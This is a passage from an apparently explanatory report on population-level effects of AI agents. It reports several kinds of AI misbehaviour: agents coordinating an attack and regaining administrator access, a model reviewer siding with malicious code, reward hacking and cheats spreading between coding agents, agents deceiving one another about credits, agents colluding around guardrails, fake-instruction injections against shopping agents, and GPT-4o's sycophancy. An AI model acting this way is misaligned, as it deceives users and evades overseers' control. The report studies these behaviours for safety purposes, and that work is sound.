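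The METR and Redwood researchers had far more access than outsiders usually get, but on terms that OpenAI set. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and answered seven agreed questions about the period from 26 June to 13 July. The inquiry did not cover the causes in training or whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. The researchers could not run the research model, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. Critics argued that such an inquiry was too narrow and too dependent on OpenAI's goodwill to count as independent. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. It acknowledges that worries about discouraging companies from inviting investigators affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but says it stands by its conclusions.

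Access improved as the work went on. OpenAI checked the first 285 or so records and found that they covered only about 30% of the activity in the attack. The final set of about 1,300 records covered more than 90% of the activity on the main board, so missing records are unlikely to change the basic sequence of events.

A more serious difficulty is that most records were too long for people to read in full, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying. When one instance reviewed malicious code that had been submitted under a harmless description, it suggested that the concern might be overstated because other agents on the board had approved the submission. The investigators saw no evidence of deliberate lying, but warned that the model's summaries may make the agents look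 better coordinated or less deceptive than they were. The message counts and the timing of the attack are therefore more reliable than the accounts of why agents acted as they did.

### OpenAI's remedies

OpenAI stopped using the research model and its derivatives, and began rebuilding its test environment. High-risk agents must now run in more strongly isolated environments, behind several independent barriers. OpenAI is also extending automated monitoring of agents' reasoning to training and testing, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity. If staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they are expected to pause the work.

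OpenAI says that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. On finding the board, one wrote, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". A quieter group, whose members each did something that looked harmless, would be harder to catch by reading one agent at a time. Missed detection was also only part of the failure, since staff had already found a board in June and let the run continue. A new response plan, which treats unauthorised coordination between agents or between test runs as a reason to escalate, may help more with that problem.

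OpenAI also plans to expand its training and tests for interactions among agents, so that messages from unverified channels influence them less. GPT-6 Astra's refusal to follow improper instructions on a simulated message board is encouraging, but that test had only one live agent. The July agents, by contrast, read replies from peers who had adapted to their particular problem, and some faced personal pressure to keep a promise.

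What a group of agents leaves behind can also affect later agents. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model in a separate test found material from the earlier agents and used it to regain administrator access to the shared service. Erasing such material would keep later agents from using it, but published accounts of the attack could still enter later models' training data.

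## Models acting in a world their own outputs have changed

In September 2026, arXiv received 40,363 papers, almost twice as many as two years earlier. Researchers in physics, mathematics and computer science post papers on this website before peer review, and volunteer moderators check them. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, attributes part of the rise to AI tools and reports that the month's submissions led to almost 9,000 support tickets. From 1 October, arXiv allowed each submitter only two papers a month. October submissions still rose to a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

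Submissions to arXiv grew by about 10% a year between September 2016 and September 2024, and by about 40% a year after that. At the earlier rate, arXiv would have received about 25,000 papers in September 2026, over 15,000 fewer than it did. We cannot tell from the totals how many of the extra papers involved AI, or judge the cap from a single month. The cap applies only to the person who submits a paper, and the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expected large collaborations to get round it by having members take turns submitting.

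With the cap, arXiv had tightened its rules at least three times in about a year. It had already stopped accepting most computer science reviews and position papers that had not passed peer review (The Decoder). By July 2026, authors who submitted unchecked AI output, such as references to papers that don't exist, risked a year's suspension under what CERN Courier (2026) called a "one-strike rule". An agent that helps someone post a third paper in a month now faces a limit that did not exist in September, even if its weights are the same.

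As with Anthropic's flooded job queue, the problem was the total number of requests, not any single one. Avasthi (2026) objects that arXiv based its limit on how much its volunteers can read rather than on how much science people are doing. Avasthi had Claude organise these complaints into a blog post, so a model also contributed to the argument over the rule.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

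People usually test a forecasting model by comparing its forecasts with past outcomes. That works for the weather, which does not respond to forecasts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies "performative" predictions, which change the outcomes they are about. In one of its examples, a bank predicts that a customer is likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

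Suppose that an outcome averages 10 when nobody publishes a forecast, and that publishing a forecast f changes the average to

10 + f/2.

A forecast of 10 fits the old data perfectly, but once it is public the outcome averages 15. A model retrained on the new data forecasts 15, which raises the average outcome to 17.5, and forecasting 17.5 raises it to 18.75. Each retraining halves the distance between the forecast and 20, so the forecasts settle at 20, where the forecast equals the average outcome.

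Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if it is the best model for the data that its own use produces. They prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β.

Here ε is the sensitivity of the world, meaning how far the data can shift for each unit of change in the model. γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, the penalty for a wrong prediction, and β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change as the model or the data change. For squared error, γ and β are both 2, so ε must be below 1, and in the example it is one half. If each unit of forecast moved the outcome by 1.5 instead, successive forecasts would be 10, 25 and 47.5, and each retraining would increase the error.

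When people react abruptly, there may be no stable forecast. Suppose drivers avoid a road if the published chance of a jam is 50% or more, and otherwise all use it and cause a jam. A forecast of 100% leaves the road empty, so the retrained model forecasts 0%, which fills the road again. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proposes looking for a stable mixture of models instead. If the forecaster publishes 50% on half the days and 49% on the others, jams occur on half the days, and both forecasts are about as accurate as any fixed number could be.

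Stability only means that the forecast matches the data, and the data may have become worse. If the outcome in the first example were defaults per 100 loans, the bank would end up with an accurate model and twice as many defaults. Retraining can even settle on the worst possible choice, as *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) points out. Suppose that a shop pays ½q² to stock q units of a product and sells each at a price p. At a fixed price, the most profitable choice is q = p. But suppose too that stocking more makes the product better known, so that p = 0.75q. A shop that keeps adjusting to the latest price then cuts its stock by a quarter each time and drifts towards selling nothing. Its actual profit is

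0.75q² − 0.5q² = 0.25q²,

which is lowest when q is zero.

A prediction's effect on the outcome also depends on how many people act on the prediction. If the effect in the forecasting example is proportional to the audience, a trial with 1% of the audience would move the average from 10 to only 10.05, and the forecast would look excellent. Examining the model more carefully would not reveal the problem, because the problem depends on how many people use the model.

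The original theory assumes that a model produces the same data every time someone deploys it. The arXiv case does not fit this assumption, because the moderators reacted to a backlog that had built up. The 2026 work on mixtures extends to settings with this kind of memory, but applying it to arXiv would still require estimating how authors and moderators respond.

### Loops within one deployment

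A model can react to the effects of its own output without retraining, because those effects return as text in its context. Pan, Jones, Jagadeesan and Steinhardt studied this in 2024, in *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*. In one experiment, an agent wrote a tweet about a news story and then repeatedly rewrote it to make it more engaging, with its earlier attempts in view. Another language model, rather than a real audience, judged engagement. GPT-4's tweets became more engaging and more toxic. In a second experiment, agents used simulated tools and met errors that blocked the obvious way to finish a task, and one GPT-3.5 agent tried to delete protected files.

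Pan and colleagues called this in-context reward hacking, because the agent pursues its stated goal in ways that harm things the user left out of that goal. The goal and the weights stay the same, but each round gives the agent a new starting point, so a test that stops after the first tweet would miss the trend.

Wan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LCO*, repeated both experiments with the same two models and two openly available ones:

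| Model | Tweet runs in which toxicity tended to rise | Tool tasks with unsafe behavior |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 55% | 32% |
| GPT-4 | 76% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 69% | 22% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 85% | 33% |

The tweet figures make the effect look larger than it is, because toxicity would tend to rise in about half the runs even if it varied only at random. GPT-3.5's 55% is therefore close to no effect on this measure, but Llama's 85% is far above what chance would produce.

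Wan and colleagues also tried a loop with several agents, in which every agent saw the most engaging tweet from the last round. They report that harmful side effects were strongly reinforced under competition, but toxicity rose in fewer of GPT-4's runs with competitors (69%) than in those where the agent saw only its own tweets (76%).

The number of errors an agent encounters can matter more. GPT-3.5 behaved unsafely in 10% of tool tasks with no simulated errors, 32% with up to two errors per task, and 8% with up to three, perhaps because the agent gave up sooner. A tester who tried only the conditions with no errors and with up to three would have missed the increase.

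These four models are old, but newer ones have similar weaknesses. In *Specification Self-Correction* (2025), models given instructions with a loophole exploited it in 50% to 70% of cases at first. Having the model rewrite the flawed instructions usually reduced this by more than 90%. *COBALT* (2026) gave coding models feedback from faulty tests and found that even the latest models often abandoned correct programs to pass those tests.

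Feedback also changed the results in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, the study in which ordinary coding agents read code from agents trained to cheat. GPT-5.5 copied the more infectious of two cheats in under 1% of its first attempts. When its first attempt failed and it could revise the code after seeing the test results, it cheated in roughly 15% to 25% of cases. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because the second counts only tasks the agent had already failed, but they show that first attempts may reveal little about later ones.

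### When the original source has left

The same study followed cheating along chains of agents, where each agent saw programs by the previous agent that had passed the tests. Only the first agent in a chain learned from the trained cheat. On hard problems, cheating often continued without it, and in some chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents it became more common. The comments in the code also came to justify the cheat more often and more persuasively, so later agents read a more convincing case for it than the first agent had.

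Whether a rare cheat spreads depends on

R = kθ/u,

where k is the number of earlier programs each agent sees, θ is the chance that it cheats successfully after seeing exactly one cheat among them, and u is the chance that it passes the tests when it sees none. The cheat spreads if R is above 1 and dies out if R is below 1. Suppose that agents see five programs and that θ is 4%. On problems that they solve 40% of the time, R is 0.5, because honest solutions crowd out the cheats. On problems that they solve 10% of the time, R is 2. The same agents could pass a test on easy problems and still spread cheating on hard ones.

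In other trials, a separate reviewing agent blocked most of the cheats. But most reviewers let more cheats through when they could see that the code had passed the tests, and even the strictest reviewers rejected some honest solutions.

A social feed creates a milder loop. *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence* (Usman and Williamson, 2026) compares agents with and without a feed on a small scale, a comparison missing for Moltbook. Groups of 12 agents wrote short posts about platform policy for six rounds. In some groups each agent saw only the topic, and in others it also saw five posts from the previous round, ranked by the agents' likes.

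The feed made the final posts more similar in wording, but only by about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. This increase was statistically clear in both sets of models tested. Agents with a minority opinion became slightly more likely to change sides in the set of smaller models, but the result for the larger models was inconclusive. The comparison cannot separate the effect of ranking from that of seeing other posts at all, and six rounds may be too few for a slow drift to build up. Still, it is decent evidence that a feed can produce some convergence by itself.

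### When audience reactions change the weights

The effects of the loops described so far disappear when the context or shared record does. They can last longer if a developer trains the model on how people respond. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. On social media, a 7.5% gain in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. The side effect was much smaller in sales, where deceptive marketing rose 14.0% as sales rose 6.3%. The models had instructions to stay truthful in every case. These are relative changes, so disinformation may have nearly tripled from a low level. Simulated audiences may also reward different things from real ones.

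Some experimental agents update their weights on their own output during a task. *No Time Like the Present* (2026) describes how this can trap an agent in a loop, because each update makes its recent text more likely and that text is then used for the next update. Repetition in the text was a useful warning sign, and giving repeated words less weight in training improved the agents' results.

### Training on the text of earlier models

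A model's text can also reach its successors through their training data. In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues tested an extreme version of this in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it generate a replacement for those articles, trained the next model on the replacement, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a passage about medieval church architecture by listing jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

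In model collapse, models trained on the outputs of earlier models lose some of the original material. Rare material tends to disappear first because a limited sample may not include it. Something that appears once in 1,000 documents on average has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of 1,000. If it is absent, the next model is not trained on it and cannot pass it on.

In a reply the same year, *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser and colleagues pointed out that new text normally adds to the old text instead of replacing it. When they kept the original data and added each generation's output to it, small models of language, images and molecules no longer collapsed.

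A simple case shows why keeping the data helps. Suppose that each generation estimates an average from a sample of fixed size, then produces the next sample around its estimate. Let v be the variance of the error from one sample. If each sample replaces the last, the errors add up, and after t generations the variance is tv. If every sample stays in the pool, the sample from generation t makes up only 1/t of the data, so it adds v/t² to the variance. The total is

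v(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/t²),

which never exceeds about 1.64v.

| Generation | Error variance if data are replaced | Error variance if data are kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | v | v |
| 10 | 10v | 1.55v |
| 100 | 100v | 1.63v |

This protection works because random errors partly cancel, so it does not fully stop an error that always points the same way. If every model shifts its output by b, the pooled estimate after t generations is off by b(1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/t), or about 1.9b after ten generations and 4.2b after a hundred. That is far less than the 99b that replacement would produce after a hundred generations, but it keeps growing. Models do have consistent habits. For example, several of Anthropic's agents independently chose the same story title. Keeping human text should therefore prevent dramatic collapse, but some of these habits could still build up slowly.

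The web probably resembles the second case more than the first, since old pages stay in archives and developers choose what to train on. Models already produce a large share of new text. In October 2025, the marketing firm Graphite estimated from a sample of 65,000 web articles that about half of new ones were mostly AI-written, and that the share had stopped growing quickly. The estimate relies on an automatic detector, and it counts web articles, not the text in developers' training sets.

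### Text about misbehaving AI

Training data also include descriptions of how AI systems behave, from science fiction to safety research. If models learn from these how AI normally behaves, accounts of misbehavior might make later models misbehave. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varying only the text about AI. They trained one model on ordinary web text and another on the same text with most discussion of AI filtered out. For two more models, they added invented documents to the ordinary text, making up about 1% of the total. These documents showed AI systems in difficult situations, behaving badly in one model's data and well in the other's.

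Each model then answered questions that offered a choice between a good action and a bad one. One set of questions came from articles and a second set came from textbooks. Tice and colleagues had based the invented documents only on the set from articles.

| Training text | Bad choices, article questions | Bad choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
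| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The evidence that bad examples do harm is weak. Adding them raised the rate from 45% to 51% on the questions that had inspired the documents and had no effect on the others. With only two options, a model that picked at random would score 50%, so the increase may be weak evidence of a tendency to misbehave. The rate fell more after filtering, but the filter removed nearly all discussion of AI, good and bad, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the bad examples.

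Good examples had a much stronger effect, which carried over to the textbook questions and largely survived later training in helpfulness and safety. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI made bad choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. After the same training, the model with added bad examples behaved better than the ordinary one, although Tice and colleagues found that other ways of adding such text caused a lasting increase in bad choices.

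Multiple-choice answers may not predict what an agent does. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a test on a model similar to its o4-mini, using documents from the same collection. OpenAI trained one version on the good examples, one on the bad and one on neither, then gave all three the same training in reasoning. On the multiple-choice questions, the versions ranked in the expected order, but the gaps were smaller. In realistic conversations, both versions trained on the extra documents did at least as well as the one trained on neither. On tests of agents, which included impossible coding tasks, all three had about the same average score.

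One possible reason is that documents of either kind make the model more aware of what counts as misbehavior, which later training can build on. But OpenAI used about 340 million tokens of these documents, roughly a sixteenth of the amount Tice and colleagues used, and added them only after the main training. Using more documents or adding them earlier might have had more effect. OpenAI also left out safety training, so the experiment does not show how the documents would interact with it.

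The AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argues that later training matters much more than what a model reads in its initial training. It notes that Claude mostly behaves like the helpful assistant Anthropic trained it to be, despite the stories about murderous machines in its training data. OpenAI's results fit this view. Still, good examples had a lasting benefit in the smaller models, which is a reason not to dismiss early training altogether, especially since developers can add such text cheaply. Most of the benefit remained when Tice and colleagues added the text only in the last tenth of initial training.

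Unlike the other loops, this one leaves its result in the weights, so a test of one copy of the new model could detect it. But the test would not identify the cause, because the new model differs from the old one in many ways. Both experiments also used invented documents, while later models will read about real events such as the Hugging Face attack, including the methods the agents used. To find out whether those accounts affect behavior, a developer would have to train otherwise identical models with and without them, then compare how they act when given tools and a task they cannot complete honestly.

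## Emergence World and other simulated societies used as tests

In a simulated society, researchers put a group of AI agents in an artificial town or market and record what the agents do to one another and their surroundings over time. Researchers can stop the simulation, change one thing and start again, which outsiders could not do with Moltbook. In 2026, the company Emergence AI ran the same ten-character town with different models. One version had no recorded crimes, and in another every agent died within four days.

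### From Smallville to Emergence World

Each agent in a simulated society is a language model with a written role and a store of memories. On an agent's turn, a program gives the model its role, some of its memories and a description of its surroundings. The model chooses an action, and an engine determines whether the action succeeds and updates the shared world. Researchers then measure outcomes for the whole group, such as how many agents survive or how evenly they share money.

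Joon Sung Park and colleagues at Stanford set the pattern in 2023 with Smallville, a simulated town of 25 "generative agents". They built it to produce believable behavior, not to test safety. Each agent recorded what it saw, rated its memories for importance, and periodically drew general conclusions from recent ones, which it also stored. When the researchers gave one agent the idea of throwing a Valentine's Day party, the agents passed on the invitation in conversation and some of them attended.

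Google DeepMind's Concordia, released the same year, works like a tabletop role-playing game. An agent states in ordinary language what it wants to do, and a "game master", usually another language model, decides what happens. Researchers can set up almost any situation this way, but the game master's mistakes become facts in the simulated world. In 2024, the startup Altera avoided this problem in Project Sid by putting large groups of agents in the video game Minecraft, whose code determines what each action does. Altera's agents took up specialised jobs and spread a religion.

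These runs were short. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) reports that Smallville ran for up to seven simulated days and Project Sid for four hours. Its own simulation ran for 15 days.

### One town, five populations

Emergence World has more than 40 places, and an agent's location limits what it can do. For example, agents can vote only at the town hall. Every agent's energy falls constantly, and an agent dies when its energy reaches zero. Recharging costs credits. Each agent starts with three credits and can earn more by presenting its achievements to the others, who vote on grants. It can also ask for gifts or steal. Proposals that win 70% approval can change the constitution, create an agent or remove one. Ordinary code handles most actions, but a language model acting as town hall administrator carries out the proposals that pass.

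Akkil and colleagues ran four towns, each with ten copies of a different model, and a fifth with a mixture of all four models. All five towns had the same roles, rules and starting conditions. The crime counts below come from Emergence AI's own report, *Emergence World*, and the other figures come from the paper.

| Model | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | New constitutional articles | Confirmed deceptions |
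|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 32 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 12 | 5 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | 15 | 12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 (within 4 days) | 183 | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 (within 7 days) | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The Grok agents began fighting within hours. Blackbox, the town's intelligence specialist, punched the conflict mediator, who hit back at once, and thefts followed a little over an hour later. The GPT-5-mini agents rarely broke the law, but they neglected to keep themselves alive and never cast a vote. The Claude agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, and 98% of the votes were in favour. Akkil and colleagues call the Claude town a stable deliberative government, although approval above 85% counts as rubber-stamping on their own scale.

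The exact counts are unreliable. The paper reports 352 crimes in the mixed town, but its breakdown by agent adds up to 237. It also lists 28 acts of arson by Flora, one of the Gemini agents, in a table and 56 in a later account of the same run. Neither discrepancy is large enough to explain the difference between no crimes in one town and hundreds in another.

### Lies in the peaceful town

The Claude town had the most confirmed deceptions despite having no recorded crimes. Typically, an agent told others it had no credits and would shut down unless someone sent it one, when the town's ledger showed it had credits left. A count of punches, thefts and fires would not have included these deceptions.

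Akkil and colleagues found these lies by having a language model flag suspicious actions and then checking each flag against the ledger and other records. The check was necessary because, in the other towns, the records confirmed only 21 of the 52 actions the model flagged as deceptive. Some of the rest were accurate reports of thefts that the model had assumed were made up. The agents also talked about corruption far more than they engaged in it. In the Grok town they made about 25 offers to trade something for a vote, but the researchers could confirm only two such trades and no completed bribes across all five towns.

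The Claude agents' lead in deceptions partly reflects how deceptions were counted and how long their town lasted. A lie told to five neighbours counts five times, and the Claude agents' flagged actions came from only about six episodes. Their town also lasted much longer than the Grok town, and their 18 deceptions in 15 days is about the same rate as the Grok agents' 4 in 4 days.

One apparent lie in the mixed town may have been an honest mistake caused by an error in the engine. The agents there passed a proposal to create a newcomer called Lux. The town hall marked the proposal as implemented, but Lux never appeared. The survivors spent days preparing to welcome Lux and published a letter to it. The audit later counted a claim about Lux as misinformation because no such agent existed, but the agent that made the claim may have believed the town hall's record.

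### What changed when the models mixed

Emergence AI's most prominent safety claim is that Claude agents were peaceful among themselves but used intimidation and theft when placed with other models. The company concludes that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from its peers.

The evidence is one episode. The mixed town had two Claude agents, and one of them never broke the law. The other, Kade, threatened Flora once and stole from it twice, after Flora had burned down Kade's home twice and the library twice. Kade did nothing else of the kind in 4,122 actions. In the all-Claude town, the agent with the same role had a clean record over 1,826 actions, but at the mixed town's rate it would still have had one about a quarter of the time:

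(1 − 3/4,122)^1,826 ≈ 0.26.

The other nine agents in the Claude town were also law-abiding, so chance is probably not the whole explanation. Provocation is a better explanation than learned norms, because nobody in the Claude town was burning down houses. A tester could check for provocation with one live copy and a scripted arsonist, but would first have to think of including arson in the test.

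Grok agents changed more, and in the opposite direction. They broke the law in 4.6% of their actions when they lived only with other Grok agents, and in 0.4% in the mixed town. At the first rate, the three Grok agents in the mixed town would have committed about 105 violations, but they committed 10. Akkil and colleagues suggest that law-abiding neighbours restrained them. The roles could also explain part of the drop, since Grok agents filled only three of the ten in the mixed town.

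Retaliation could produce a fall this large without any change in norms. Suppose that each violation provokes m further violations on average. Then s unprovoked violations grow to

s(1 + m + m² + …) = s/(1 − m).

If victims or their friends respond to half of all violations with another violation, the total is twice what it would be without retaliation, and if they respond to nine in ten, it is ten times as high. Moving an agent from a town where nearly every violation is returned to one where hardly any are could therefore cut its violations by a factor of ten, even if it starts fights as often as before. Retaliation would also make small differences between models look very large once ten copies live together.

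Akkil and colleagues also point out that crime in the mixed town rose quickly and then levelled off, which they think may show the population restraining itself. A simpler explanation, found in the company's report, is that seven of the ten agents had died.

### A market with 400 agents

The residents of Emergence World act for themselves. *Guardrails Between Agents*, a follow-up on enforcing rules in the same simulated world, notes that many real tasks instead involve agents from several organisations, such as a buyer's agent and a seller's agent, with nobody in control of them all. Microsoft had built such a simulation the year before, *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), in which some agents shop for customers and others sell for businesses. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, which were either Mexican restaurants or contractors.

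A customer might want a certain dish from a restaurant with live music. The customer's agent searches the listings, writes to businesses, receives offers and pays for one. The customer's benefit is

U = V × F − P,

where P is the price, V is what the order is worth to the customer, and F is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. Bansal and colleagues set V at twice the average price. An order that costs an average $20 is therefore worth $20 to the customer after payment if it fits, and loses $20 if it does not.

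When the search returned only the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total benefit. An ordinary keyword search lowered the total, and giving agents more businesses to choose from lowered it further. When that search returned 100 results instead of three, total benefit fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 at its minimal reasoning setting, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.

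Falls this steep do not require many more bad purchases. If every customer pays the average price P and a fraction f of purchases fit, the average benefit is

2P × f − P = P(2f − 1).

If f drops from 90% to 72%, the benefit drops from 0.8P to 0.44P, a loss of 45%. Most models still wrote to only a few businesses, no matter how many they could see. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote to all of them but did no better. Bansal and colleagues suspect that longer lists led agents into conversations with unsuitable businesses, some of which made their offers early.

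Across the models, agents chose the first offer they received between 60% and 100% of the time, and hardly ever chose the third. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of responding first at 10 to 30 times, though in the smallest case, GPT-4.1 hiring a contractor, it was 4.5 times (60% compared with 13.3%). The order of the search results had much less effect on the leading models.

An agent loses by taking the first offer only when the offers differ. Suppose suitable offers are spread evenly between $8 and $12 and arrive in random order. An agent that takes the first pays $10 on average, while one that waits for three and takes the cheapest pays $9. Taking the first offer would also give sellers a reason to answer faster instead of charging less.

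Bansal and colleagues then let some businesses lie in their descriptions, using fake awards, invented reviews, scare stories about competitors, or text disguised as instructions to the customer's agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of the tricks but was vulnerable to the strongest fake instructions in the restaurant market. GPT-4o and two small open models often sent every payment to the dishonest business when it used fake instructions.

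A tester could measure much of this with a single copy and three prepared offers, because it concerns how one agent chooses. Finding out how sellers respond to the bias requires a market. But the simulated businesses did not learn from past sales, so the experiment could not show whether they would start competing on speed. Bansal and colleagues call this kind of adaptation a natural extension.

### Prompts, repeats and pretence

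Some of the crime in Emergence World comes from how its designers wrote the characters, so a model that breaks the law there may be playing its character well. Agents have a need called Influence, and the instructions list punching and intimidating people among the ways to restore it, before adding that physical violence is criminal. The description of the arson tool reserves it for characters "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". The conflict mediator's role is to "manufacture productive conflict", through physical confrontation if necessary, and the intelligence specialist is told, "Take what you can".

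The rules on lying are also confusing. Akkil and colleagues list deception among the explicit prohibitions but classify it as a "soft" violation, which they define as one that breaks no explicit rule.

Akkil and colleagues reply that the criminal tools are there to create moral dilemmas. Real agents also have goals that conflict with rules. All four models had the same script, so the script alone cannot explain why Gemini agents committed hundreds of crimes and Claude agents none. But it could still account for much of the size of the gap, since a model that takes role-play more seriously would break more laws in this town without being more dangerous at work. Running the town again with neutral roles, and without the suggestion that violence brings influence, would help distinguish commitment to role-play from danger at work. Other researchers could do this because the developers have released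 the prompts and logs.

Another weakness is the small number of runs. The company ran each town several times and says the broad outcome was always the same, but the published figures come from one run of each. The ten agents in a run affect one another, so for most purposes they count as one observation, not ten. Even if five runs all matched, the town could still turn out differently up to 45% of the time, at the usual 95% confidence level. Bansal and colleagues ran each experiment five times and reported how much the results varied.

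As in Vending-Bench, agents may also act differently because they know the world is artificial. Emergence World tells each agent which model powers it and that it is an AI in an "agent civilization". One Gemini agent, Mira, began posting on the town billboard to see whether it could influence the humans watching. An agent that knows its world is artificial might treat theft as part of a game, or might behave better because it has an audience. The results do not show which effect is stronger.

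Losing a home or food in a simulation harms nobody outside it, but this matters less for a model than it would for a person in an experiment, because a model responds only to the text it receives. However, no simulation produces quite the same text as a real task. Real agents have owners who step in and accounts that companies can suspend, and their work has little to do with survival.

### The case for long simulations

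Emergence AI's main defence is that ordinary tests set a discrete task and produce a score within hours, while agents in use will run for weeks. The researchers also told Live Science (*AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive*, 2026) that the models turned to crime because they had ample time to develop distinct personalities. The Grok town fits this explanation poorly, because its agents were fighting on the first day.

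The Claude town is a much better example of behavior that a short test would miss. The model that searched for violations flagged nothing there for the first nine days, then 29 actions over the rest of the run, so a one-week test would have made the town look honest. Eleven of the flags came from experiments in which agents spread false claims to see how the others would react, so not all 29 were lies for gain.

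Verdict reports that Emergence AI's study also uses the simulations to argue for "stronger guardrails grounded in formal verification", meaning limits that software enforces and that engineers can prove will hold. The company sells agent systems to businesses, so it has a commercial interest in how customers think about agent safety. Its technical argument holds for actions that software can block, such as an arson command, whatever the agent's goals. But the Claude agents deceived one another in ordinary messages, which blocking arson commands would not prevent. The company has continued this line of work, and Angelo (2026), in *AI agents collude to bypass guardrails, a new study shows*, reports its September finding that agents can easily team up to get around safety restrictions.

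Akkil and colleagues make no causal claims about the models and say the study is not a ranking. They used cheaper versions of each company's models, which newer models have since surpassed. The simulations are good evidence that certain things can happen, such as a group that commits no crimes but still lies about money, but weak evidence of how often they would happen elsewhere.

Comparing a simulation with real behavior is the most direct way to find out how well its results apply outside the simulation. In 2024, Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each, built an agent from each interview, and compared the agents' answers to a standard social survey with the subjects' own. The agents matched their subjects' answers 85% as well as the subjects matched their own answers two weeks later. This supports using such agents to predict survey responses, but it does not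 show that a town full of them would behave like a real town. Neither Akkil and colleagues nor Bansal and colleagues compare their results with the behavior of agents in actual use.

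## The 2025 GPT-4o update: finding population effects after release

After releasing a model, a developer can see how it behaves with real people instead of simulated ones. In April 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's GPT-4o model and found within days that the new version flattered users and went along with their doubts, anger and impulses. Researchers call this sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as a single-minded pursuit of human approval. OpenAI withdrew the update, although most of its pre-release checks had looked good.

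### How the update passed its checks

OpenAI trains such updates partly by reinforcement learning, using several reward signals to score the model's responses. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that this update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

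An invented example shows how safe changes can add up to an unsafe one. Suppose that an honest answer scores 8 on the main reward and 4 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If approval has weight w and the main reward has weight 1 − w, training favours flattery when

6(1 − w) + 9w > 8(1 − w) + 4w,

that is, when w is above 2/7, or about 29%. A change that moves 15% of the weight to approval is safe, but two of them bring w to 30%.

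OpenAI's offline tests, which run a model on prepared questions, generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, and no launch test tracked sycophancy. In a small A/B test, which gives some users the new version and others the old one, people seemed to like the update. Some of the expert testers who chat with each model before launch said its behavior felt slightly off, but sycophancy was not on their list of things to check. OpenAI released the update despite their concerns because the offline and A/B test results were good.

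Willison (2025) thinks the biggest mistake was trusting the automated tests and the A/B test over the experts. That is clearly right in hindsight. It is harder to say how much the experts' unease should have counted at the time, because OpenAI does not report how often testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out well.

A more basic flaw in the A/B test was that it used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as one of its measures, and OpenAI had just trained the model to improve those ratings. A larger trial would have had the same flaw, so it would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion.

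OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. It watched early usage and user feedback, and by Sunday it was clear something was wrong. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that every copy receives. This quickly removed much of the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

### What only wide use could reveal

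A better test of one copy would probably have caught the sycophancy. A tester could describe a reckless plan or a false belief to the model and see whether it agreed. OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its launch process. The problem could appear without the copies interacting or sharing anything, so it was not a group effect, unlike the attack on Hugging Face.

Wide use revealed what the testers should have been looking for. OpenAI says that people had started to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen much less of even a year earlier. The rate of harm in use is roughly

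(how often a risky situation arises) × (how often the model then responds badly).

The first number depends on the users, and a developer can learn it only from them. Testers can estimate the second by testing one copy, if they know which situations to try.

The mistake also reached many people because ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update gave every copy of GPT-4o the same new tendency within about a day, so this was a correlated failure triggered by the update.

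### Staged rollouts and their arithmetic

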